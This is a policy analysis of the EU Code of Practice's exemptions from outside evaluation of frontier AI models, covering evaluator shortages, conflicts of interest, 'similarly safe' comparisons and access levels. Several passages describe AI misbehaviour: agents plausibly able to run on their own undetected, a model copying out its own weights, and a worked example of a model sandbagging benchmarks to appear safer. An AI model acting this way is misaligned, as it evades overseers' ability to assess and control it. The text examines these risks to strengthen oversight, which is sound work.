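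METR, the non-profit with staff inside Anthropic, publishes the most about itself. Its website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and is funded mostly by donations. It wrote in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The $15 million total is 3% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that Illinois will require to be audited, so the largest developers could easily afford several organisations of this size.

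A small organisation can evaluate models from several developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents in use inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. But the study covers only the loss of human control, one of the four risks that the Code always requires outsiders to test.

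Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, also focuses on loss of control. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. None of these three specialises in the manipulation of large populations, so a company that says it could not find an evaluator is easier to believe if the risk is manipulation than if it is loss of control.

Governments also run testing bodies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British and American institutes test frontier models before release, but membership does not mean that a country can do so. Political decisions can also make a public evaluator unavailable. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the Trump administration had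 blocked American developers from giving the British institute early access to models, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026. During the block, an American developer could truthfully have reported that one of the world's most experienced evaluators was unavailable.

Large commercial firms could add the most evaluators, but their staff mostly have other skills. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company, write that accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written framework, as Illinois will require, but have yet to combine that with expertise in frontier models. They say specialist laboratories have that expertise but test models rather than certify compliance. They add that many of these laboratories have research relationships with developers. The Illinois act forbids financial interests, which a joint research project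 need not involve, so the Malackowskis overstate the rule when they say it forbids such relationships.

Under the Code, an evaluator must also be qualified. Its appendix on testing teams suggests a doctorate, a published test method or three years' relevant work as evidence of expertise, and accepts equivalent experience in a new field. A young organisation could meet these criteria. Security may be harder, since an evaluator needs "appropriate" protocols for protecting information. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key for running publicly available models, though METR believes attackers reached nothing sensitive in either incident. A developer that didn't want to find a qualified evaluator could cite such a disclosure as proof that the evaluator was unqualified. The AI Office should be wary of that argument, because accepting it would penalise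 evaluators for being open about attacks.

### A rough count of the teams needed

The Code's drafting chairs expected its safety chapter to bind 5 to 15 developers. Suppose each releases three models a year that are too new to count as similarly safe. Those 15 to 45 models would each need a separate outside evaluation for each of at least four risks. If one evaluation takes a team 20 business days, a team could do perhaps ten a year and use the remaining weeks to improve its tests. The developers would then need two to five teams for each risk, or about eight to twenty in all.

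A few dozen organisations could plausibly supply that many. But six new models a year would double the estimate, which also assumes that the work is spread evenly over the year. If four developers all planned to launch in October, two biology teams could not serve them, even if both teams had been idle in June.

The specialists who could evaluate models are also needed for other work. The six METR employees working inside Anthropic cannot spend that time testing another company's model. Developers must also have auditors under the White House Accord and, from 2028, in Illinois, and those auditors will want staff who understand frontier models.

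### The calendar of a search

The Code suggests eight weeks for a public call and an evaluation. That does not include the time to choose an evaluator, sign a contract and set up access, and two weeks would be quick for those steps. The table shows two searches for someone to evaluate a model that a company plans to release on Monday 1 November 2027.

| Step | Early search | Late search |
|---|---|---|
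| Public call (20 business days) | 23 August to 17 September | 4 to 29 October |
| Contract and access (two weeks) | 20 September to 1 October | No time left |
| Evaluation (20 business days) | 4 to 29 October | No time left |
| Release | 1 November | 1 November |

Both calls stay open for exactly as long as the Code suggests. In the late search, the call closes on the Friday before release, so every evaluator who answers has to say that it cannot finish in time. The company then reports, accurately, that it failed to appoint anyone. This is why the Code asks for early search efforts, although it does not say how early. A sensible test would be whether an evaluator who replied on the last day of the call could still have completed the work before the planned release. The AI Office could apply it by comparing the date of the call with the company's internal launch plans. The company might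 answer that it moved the launch forward to match a competitor, but that was its own decision and is not evidence of a shortage of evaluators.

A search that starts only somewhat late is harder to deal with. If the company in the example had published its call on 6 September, an evaluator would have had ten business days to run the test. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess its GPT-6 Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end received four days.

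If an evaluator accepts such terms, the company has its outside evaluation and doesn't need an exemption. The signatory would still have to give the evaluator adequate time, and four days is a fifth of what the Code considers appropriate in most cases. But the AI Office is more likely to examine a report that lists no outside evaluator than one that lists a respected biosecurity group. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) states that outside evaluators often receive little time and limited access and information.

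Searching for new evaluators for each model is impractical because companies release models so often. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in mid-November 2025 and GPT-5.2 about four weeks later. On that schedule, a company would have to publish its call for evaluators for the second model before releasing the first. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes models as arriving faster than ever. Some releases are small updates that may qualify for the similarity exemption, but a company cannot count on the exemption before testing them.

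A company could instead sign standing agreements with evaluators for each risk and reserve several weeks of their time each year, which would complete the search before it chose which version to release. The Code allows this, since the public call is only an example of how to search. A developer that releases models regularly knows months ahead that it will need a biosecurity evaluator, even if it doesn't yet know for which model. A failed search is therefore hard to excuse for an established company, though less so for one that has just crossed the threshold. The Code lets small and medium-sized signatories ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

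### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

Like METR, other evaluators feel pressure to stay on good terms with developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who worked on the state's two auditor laws, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they are careful "because we want them to let us back in". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

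The clearest conflict of interest arises when an evaluator also sells other services to the company or sells products with it. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so a report that scared customers away from Anthropic could cost Accenture money. NPR found that neither company mentioned the possible conflict in its press release.

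METR avoids this kind of conflict by refusing payment from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. It still depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and it has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI laboratories, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

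Bak-Coleman thinks the problem extends to most of the field. He argues that many evaluators grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and that people move between evaluators, funders and developers. One of his examples is the head of the evaluator Guidelight, who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties can create different biases, since a donor who fears a catastrophe may welcome an alarming report, while one with shares in a developer may not. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in the safety of complex systems, also told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would make evaluators look more independent, but fewer people would qualify, so more searches for an evaluator would fail.

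Evaluators also depend on the company's staff, who can tell them which test to run or which document to ask for. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An evaluator that cannot talk freely with staff will learn less, even if it fully controls what it publishes.

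Under several proposals, AI companies would not pay their evaluators directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares direct payment to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She would have companies and governments pay into a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, start such a fund with its members' money, though the developers would still control that fund together. With a pool, each company could also still choose the evaluator it expects to be most lenient, unless someone else makes the choice.

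### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

The best experimental evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 study by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own private auditor, and the auditor's report went to the state regulator.

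The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories and assigned about half of them at random to a new system. Each factory in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing its own, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers later repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The other factories kept the existing system.

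Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that about 7% of readings for particles in chimney smoke broke the limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the character of the firms. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reduction.

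The result is strong evidence against letting a company both choose and pay the people who check it. But the trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. A pool that paid evaluators without assigning them to companies or having anyone repeat their tests might achieve much less.

AI evaluation also differs from pollution measurement in ways that make the new system harder to copy. An engineer can measure the same chimney again a few days later and compare the two numbers. To repeat an AI evaluation, a second team would need the same access to the same version of the model, and two honest teams could still reach different results because they prompted it differently. Random assignment also works best when many auditors can do the same job. If only two to five teams could evaluate a given risk, assignment would be closer to taking turns, and a company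 might be assigned an evaluator with a conflict of interest.

Gujarat's factory auditors competed for low fees, and many reported false numbers. An AI evaluator that wants to be invited back is probably more likely to accept a narrower test or soften its wording than to report false results, and repeat measurements would not catch this. Gujarat's factories also had reason to fear true readings, because the regulator could shut down the worst offenders. More honest evaluations of AI models would change developers' conduct only if somebody with similar power acted on them.

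### Rules for a profession that barely exists

California's AB 1405 sets the most detailed legal standard for independence. Its ban on conflicts of interest expressly covers employment. According to Mondaq, an auditor also may not assess its own earlier work, or assign anyone who in the past 12 months had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Reports must state their limitations and list remedies for any deficiencies. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the register. But the law applies only to audits of compliance with state law, so a biosecurity group that tests a model at a developer's invitation would usually fall outside it.

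Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily. It includes questions about conflicts of interest and the conditions of the evaluation, and notes that at least 20 business days are often necessary. The standard didn't get SecureBio more time with Astra, but the public knows how few days it had because SecureBio answered these questions.

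In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman identifies several gaps in AEF-1. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also doesn't address a company's power to withhold future access. AB 1405's 12-month rule and broad wording on employment interests would cover most of the employment gap. Neither text can remove the company's power over future access, because a company that grants access voluntarily can decline to renew it.

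The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks developers to use several evaluation organisations whose disagreements can become public. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it on 18 September 2026, and the number of signatories later passed 200. Under its conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control, take no reward that depends on their findings, not belong to a frontier developer, and have no other significant commercial business with one. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic, announced days before the letter, would probably fail the last condition. Using several organisations helps because a company finds it harder to punish three critics than one, but it also increases the demand for scarce teams.

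The public institutes' network added its own best-practice document for outside evaluators in July 2026. For audits, Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with tiers and specialties, standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a non-profit body to oversee auditors, using standards that the government approves. Accreditation would help most with the failed-search exemption, because a company could hardly claim that nobody qualified had come forward if, for example, an accredited biosecurity evaluator had answered its call.

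World leaders have backed the idea of qualified evaluators in more general terms. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by 22 leaders, including European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The leaders call on companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" by qualified evaluators who have sufficient access. They mention no exemptions, but they address this request to companies and do not promise to legislate. They also want countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, which would increase the supply of evaluators if it were funded.

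*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the leaders' statement is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at its launch. Nearly 30 countries had supported it by October. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. A company could keep a pledge in those terms using only its own staff.

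### Wait for evaluators, or require them?

One response to the shortage is to wait until the profession exists. The Malackowskis argue that new technologies always follow the same order: people learn to measure a risk, a profession forms around the measurement, and only then does the market trust it. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. METR was once cautious for a similar reason. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots that nobody should call audits, and that its priority was the science of evaluation.

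A mandate may also lower the quality of evaluations. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that evaluators may then struggle to persuade a company to make deeper changes. A developer that is required to hire an evaluator is likely to care less about learning from the results than one that chose to.

But evaluators need income while they wait. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. Donors have offered some funding. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, invited proposals in 2025 for work on testing AI capabilities, including from people who wanted to found new organisations. Its typical grants were $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years. Such grants can start a team, but a team that depends on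 them cannot promise a developer that it will still exist in three years.

The Malackowskis' own historical example also gives some support to a mandate. They credit the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which required companies to have their accounts checked, with building a profession of auditors. Accountants already existed, so Congress was expanding a profession rather than creating one. AI evaluation in 2026 is somewhere in between. Teams that evaluate biology, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks already exist and could grow if they had reliable customers, but a mandate to evaluate manipulation might mostly attract firms that are willing to sign a report.

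Kokotajlo also argues that a mandate would strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A company that may skip the evaluation can offer SecureBio four days, because SecureBio's only alternative is to refuse and learn nothing. If the company could not release its model without a full evaluation, SecureBio could insist on twenty days. This would help even if the number of evaluators never grew, but their time would still be limited, so some launches would have to wait.

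The EU's exemption is a compromise between these positions, but it works only if somebody knows which evaluators are available. The AI Office could publish a list of evaluators for each risk and the weeks they are free, and update it monthly. If a company then failed to find an evaluator while three listed teams were free, it would have to explain what it had offered them.

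## Can a new model be excused because it resembles a tested one?

A signatory of the EU Code does not have to look for evaluators if its new model closely resembles an earlier one that counts as safe. This makes sense in principle, since testing nearly the same model twice would reveal little and occupy a team that another developer needs. But the company has to establish the resemblance, and it may rely largely on quick, cheap tests. The earlier model also does not need to have had an outside evaluation.

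### Which earlier models count as safe

Appendix 2 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets three conditions for a "safe reference model", the earlier model in the comparison. First, the model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, its developer must have judged the risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. Second, the company making the comparison must know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, but for another developer's model only if the company has everything needed to do the full assessment itself, including the weights. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the model's risks are unacceptable.

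A model from before July 2025 can therefore qualify without any assessment under the Code, and some of those models had weak testing. In July 2025, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a report that fewer than half of the companies reviewed had disclosed substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, and that it was unclear whether the company had run its safety tests before the release. The concession matters less each year for the most capable models, because a new one will usually score well above anything from early 2025, but it could still excuse a small, cheap model.

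A newer reference model may also have had no outside evaluation. Suppose a company searches for a biosecurity evaluator but fails to appoint one, then releases its model after its own tests. That model has completed the full assessment, so it can serve as a reference. The company's next model could then be exempt because it resembles a model that no outside evaluator tested.

### How alike the new model must be

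A new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three more conditions. One is that the company must not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the model to cause that harm. For example, if the earlier model could only give written advice on biology and the new one can operate laboratory equipment, the company would be expected to foresee a new route to a weapon.

The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a "negligible" margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks that are quick and cheap to run. The company needs benchmarks for both general ability and abilities specific to the risk, and the new model must meet this condition on all of them. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

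Finally, the company must know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably and materially raise the risk, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is higher. Where it lacks information about the reference model, or its measurements may be wrong, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

Under Measure 7.3, the company must justify in its Model Report why the old model qualifies as a reference and why the new one qualifies as similar to it. If the old model later stops qualifying, for example because someone uses it in a serious attack, the company has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped, including the outside evaluation. The six-month rule does not require the company to withdraw the newer model from the market, although the company's separate duty to keep risks acceptable might.

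If a model qualifies as similarly safe, the company does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report. Companies normally have to update the reports for their most capable models every six months, but not for a model that is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified. If all its models are similarly safe, the company does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either. CSET criticised the limits on publication for reducing public scrutiny.

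### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company released Model A in March 2027, after outsiders had evaluated it for the four risks the Code always covers. It wants to release Model B in September without outside evaluation. Before looking at any scores, it decides how large a rise in them it could safely disregard. The Code gives no numbers, so the company would have to defend its choice to the AI Office.

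| Benchmark | Questions | Model A | Model B | Change, with 95% range | Largest rise to disregard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 8,000 | 71 ± 1 | 71.5 ± 1 | +0.5 (−0.9 to +1.9) | 2 | Passes |
| Cyberattacks | 600 | 42 ± 4 | 54 ± 4 | +12 (+6.3 to +17.7) | 5 | Fails |
| Biology | 600 | 58 ± 4 | 59 ± 4 | +1 (−4.7 to +6.7) | 5 | Too uncertain |
| Biology, larger test | 2,400 | 58 ± 2 | 59 ± 2 | +1 (−1.8 to +3.8) | 5 | Passes |

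The error bar on the change in score is wider than either model's own because both scores are uncertain. Two independent errors of 4 points combine to √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points.

Model B is clearly better at cyberattacks, so the company needs outside evaluators for that risk. On the smaller biology test, the score changed by one point, which is well within the error bars. But the scores are also consistent with a rise of 6.7 points, more than the company had decided it could disregard, so reporting "no significant difference" could mislead. If companies could count every unclear result as a pass, those with the smallest tests would get the exemption most easily. The Code's safety margin should prevent this by making the company allow for the uncertainty. Using four times as many questions would halve the error bars, and if the measured change were still one point, the company could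 rule out a rise of five.

The developer may then skip outside evaluation for biological weapons if it knows of no other relevant difference between the models, such as extra training on laboratory methods. The general score counts towards every risk, so a large rise in it would have ruled out the biology exemption too.

The company would still have to compare the models on manipulation and loss of control. The cyber result makes the comparison on loss of control difficult, because a model that has become much better at breaking into computers may also have become better at copying out its own weights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the Code, includes a scenario in which an AI system does this by exploiting flaws in the computers that host it.

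### What the exemption saves

Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, explains the exemption with Anthropic's three sizes of model. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, most of the evaluation work is on Opus. If outside evaluators need 20 business days for each of four risks per model, evaluating all three models would take 240 days of teams' time. The exemption would reduce that to 80, and the evaluators could spend the other 160 on two entirely new models.

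Exempting similar models also lets companies release small corrections sooner. If a company discovers that its model gives dangerous advice in one language, it should retrain and replace the model quickly. A four-week evaluation of the corrected version would leave the worse version in use for longer.

It is less clear how much of its own testing a company may skip. Campos expects developers to have "very few specific things to do" for the smaller models, and METR's template lets a developer run lighter tests on a similarly safe model. The Code's specific exemptions cover only outside evaluation, evaluators' access after release, half-yearly updates and publication, and none expressly excuses internal testing. But the six-month rule refers to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the full assessment, which suggests that the drafters had wider relief in mind. If the company must still run its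 full internal tests, the exemption saves less money, but somebody examines the model properly. Otherwise, the lightweight benchmarks might be the only tests of that risk.

### What quick tests can miss

METR warns developers that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. A model might answer exam questions about viruses no better than its predecessor, but be much better at helping a beginner work out why an experiment failed. A benchmark also cannot show an improvement if the reference model already scored close to 100%, though the Code's requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out the worst cases.

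METR's template uses similar scores as a reason for caution. It notes that the developers of three models from 2025, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, took precautions because those models might have reached a dangerous level of capability in biology. It presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has reached that level, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. If that presumption is wrong, a company applies safeguards it did not need, whereas wrongly presuming that a model is safe means nobody outside the company tests a dangerous one.

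The comparison also assumes that both models perform as well as they can. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Suppose Model B could score 64 in biology, but recognises the test and deliberately fails one in ten of the questions it could answer. It scores 57.6, just below Model A's 58, and so appears slightly safer. The company must include at least five random samples from each relevant test in its Model Report. Only 6.4% of Model B's answers would be deliberate failures, so five samples would have about a 28% chance of including one, and an official would still have to recognise it. The AI Office can ask for more samples. How much this matters depends on how often models behave this way, but Campos expected that models' awareness of their situation could "drastically undermine" evaluations in the coming years.

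Tools and computing power can also change the risk even when benchmark scores stay the same. A model that can only write text is less dangerous than the same model connected to software, known as scaffolding, that runs its code, checks the result and lets it try again. A model may also do better with more computing power to work through each problem. The Code partly allows for this by requiring the company to run the benchmarks to the same standard as its other evaluations. The company must match the tools that users are likely to have and the methods that likely attackers could apply. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, gives examples of such testing, including flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests related to weapons.

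The number of attempts matters especially for the small, cheap models that the exemption is meant to help. Suppose two models each succeed at a break-in one time in five, but the newer model costs a fifth as much to run. An attacker can then make five attempts with the new model for the price of one with the old. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, which is more than three times the 20% chance from a single attempt with the old model.

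A company that knew this would have reasonable grounds to believe that the risk had increased, and could not honestly claim the exemption. But the Code's list of differences to consider includes abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and covers tools and computing power only under a general clause. METR's template adds differences in deployment to the list, which would make them harder to overlook. If a company materially changes what a released model can do by adding tools or computing power, it must complete a new full assessment before it offers the change to customers. An exemption based on the original version should not apply after such a change without a new comparison.

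### Small steps along a chain

Suppose a company's biology test is precise enough to detect a three-point rise, but the company treats any rise of up to five points as minor and exempts the new model. If each model scores three points higher than the last, and each exempt model can become the reference for the next, five releases raise the score from 58 to 73. All five are exempt, but the last is far better at biology than the model that outsiders tested. If the releases came four weeks apart, as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did, this would take about five months.

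The Code is unclear on whether an exempt model can serve as the reference for a later one. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. The six-month rule describes exempt models as having skipped parts of that assessment, so one can argue that they have not completed it and cannot be references. A company could reply that the exemption is part of the assessment, so a model that qualified for it has done everything required. The first reading fits the Code's purpose better, since the new model is meant to be compared with one whose risks somebody has properly assessed. But even on that reading, a company could compare several successive models with a reference from before July 2025, which needs no assessment.

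### What happened with medical devices

The United States has long allowed medical devices onto the market because they resemble earlier ones. Nearly all devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The predicate can be a device from before 1976, when the modern rules began, or one that the FDA has since cleared by the same route.

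Devices can change a great deal along such a chain, and critics call this predicate creep. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009, back to 50 devices in 15 product categories. These included ordinary surgical instruments, probes that freeze tissue and a positioning system that the FDA classed with operating tables. The robot combined features of several familiar kinds of device into something new. Its ancestry is evidence of predicate creep, but can't by itself show whether the robot was unsafe.

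A metal-on-metal hip implant is a more worrying case. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) identified 95 devices in its ancestry. Lefkovich and Rothenberg explain that the implant combined three features that its maker had justified by comparison with different predicates. The maker never tested the combination in a clinical trial, and later had to recall the implant because it shed particles into patients.

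The EU Code allows a similar mistake because a company can choose a different reference model for each risk. It could show that its new model is no better at cyberattacks than one earlier model and no better at manipulation than another. But a model with both abilities may never have been tested. Such a model could persuade an employee to reveal a password and then break into the network. The company should recognise this as a new route to harm, but that depends on it thinking of the combination.

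Outsiders often cannot reconstruct how the FDA found a device equivalent to an earlier one. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) notes that chains of predicates quickly become difficult to unravel. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 later devices. Six had no public summary, although the law requires one, and none of the available summaries contained clinical data. A chain of AI models would be even harder for the public to follow, because the Code does not require companies to publish anything about a similarly safe model.

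Recalls give some indication of whether faults pass from one device to the next. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covers devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 had at least one predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a Class I recall later. This doesn't prove that they inherited a fault, since a careless maker might produce several bad devices in a row. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* adds that only about a quarter of these predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, so checking for past recalls would have missed most of them.

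A larger study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Makers recalled 11.4% of them. The probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices with three or more recalled predicates, and slightly lower for those whose most recent predicate was older. One possible reason is that an older predicate's faults have had more time to appear. By contrast, an AI company's reference model may have been on the market for only a few weeks.

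Most devices that the FDA clears because they resemble existing ones, a route called 510(k), never have a serious recall. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that 6.2% of 3,194 such devices had a recall and 0.3% had a Class I recall, the most serious kind. The FDA has defended the route on similar grounds, comparing fewer than 150 recalls over five years with more than 120,000 devices, according to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*. Full approval does not guarantee fewer recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that the probability of a recall within nine years was 32.0% for devices with full approval and 12.6% for 510(k) devices. The FDA reserves full approval for the riskiest devices, so the higher rate doesn't mean that more testing makes devices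 worse. Still, recall rates alone cannot show that 510(k) clearance is unsafe.

The low rate of serious failure is less reassuring for AI. A faulty implant harms the patients who receive it, and its maker can stop selling it. A single frontier model that helps someone release a pathogen could harm people everywhere, so even rare mistakes in judging whether a new model resembles a tested one might do too much harm.

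The EU Code is stricter than the 510(k) route in one useful way. American law lets makers claim equivalence to a recalled device, while a company under the Code cannot rely on a model it has reason to think is unacceptably risky, and must act if its reference model later loses that status. But the FDA reviews a claim of equivalence before the device goes on sale, whereas an AI company decides for itself that its model is similar enough, and the AI Office might not read the justification until after release.

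The AI Office could prevent most of the creep by requiring companies to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated for the same risk. In the example of three-point steps, the first new model would score 61 in biology and could still be exempt. The second would score 64, six points above the tested model, so its developer would need outside evaluators.

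## Do secrecy and security justify keeping evaluators out?

Giving outsiders access to a model carries some risk, since a stolen model or a leaked way around its safeguards could cause the kind of harm that evaluators are trying to prevent. A developer may object on these grounds even when its new model is far better than its last one and a qualified evaluator is available, so that neither of the EU Code's exemptions applies. But most of the danger depends on how evaluators get access and what they publish, and the developer can restrict both without cancelling the evaluation.

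### What developers fear, and what the Code lets them do about it

Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside one company could take trade secrets to a rival, according to people familiar with talks in October 2026 (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). This could happen without any dishonesty, because an engineer who has seen how one company trains its models will remember it when she evaluates another.

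An attacker could also break into an evaluator's network, use its login to reach the model and, if the evaluator had deep enough access, might copy the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot get the weights back. An evaluator's findings can be dangerous too, because criminals can learn how to get past a safeguard from a report that explains how testers did it.

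Developers also object to the work that evaluations create. Staff have to set up accounts, supervise visitors, answer questions and check reports for secrets, often just before a launch. Developers may also fear embarrassment and lawsuits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that a court once ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach at the bank.

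The Code lets a company cite secrecy or security to limit how deeply evaluators look inside a model and what the public sees. But the company must give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report unless national security law requires redactions. The burden on staff doesn't justify less access, since the company has to give evaluators engineering help. A company can't refuse all outside evaluation on any of these grounds.

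### From asking questions to looking inside

The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to make it more concrete. At the lowest level, black-box access, evaluators can query the model but cannot see its internal workings. The higher levels let them see and change more of what happens inside the model.

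| Access level | What evaluators can do | What this helps them detect | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black box) | Question the model with its safeguards switched off; read its written-out reasoning, its system prompt and an outline of its training data | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards; whether a bad answer was a refusal or a lack of ability | A version of the model that will help with harmful requests |
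| AL2 (grey box) | Also retrain the model on their own data, and see the probability it gives to each possible word | Abilities that appear only after some retraining; rare behaviour | Clues to the model's size and design; methods that defeat its safeguards |
| AL3 (white box) | Also read and alter the signals inside the model, and inspect its safety filters and detailed training data | Hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance that questions alone can miss | Training methods, and enough information to reconstruct parts of the model and possibly its weights |

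Access to a model's word probabilities helps evaluators measure rare dangerous behavior. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 1,000 times has a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can write out the answer, look up how likely the model is to produce each successive word, and multiply those probabilities to get the one-in-10,000 figure without waiting for the answer to appear. This works only for answers the evaluator thought of writing out. The same probabilities can also reveal the model's internal dimensions, which a competitor would like to know.

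None of the levels of access requires the company to hand over a copy of the weights. Even with white-box access, evaluators can send instructions to the company's servers and receive only measurements back, or they can work on its premises. Carefully chosen measurements can still reveal something about the weights, so the company needs to limit and log what evaluators request.

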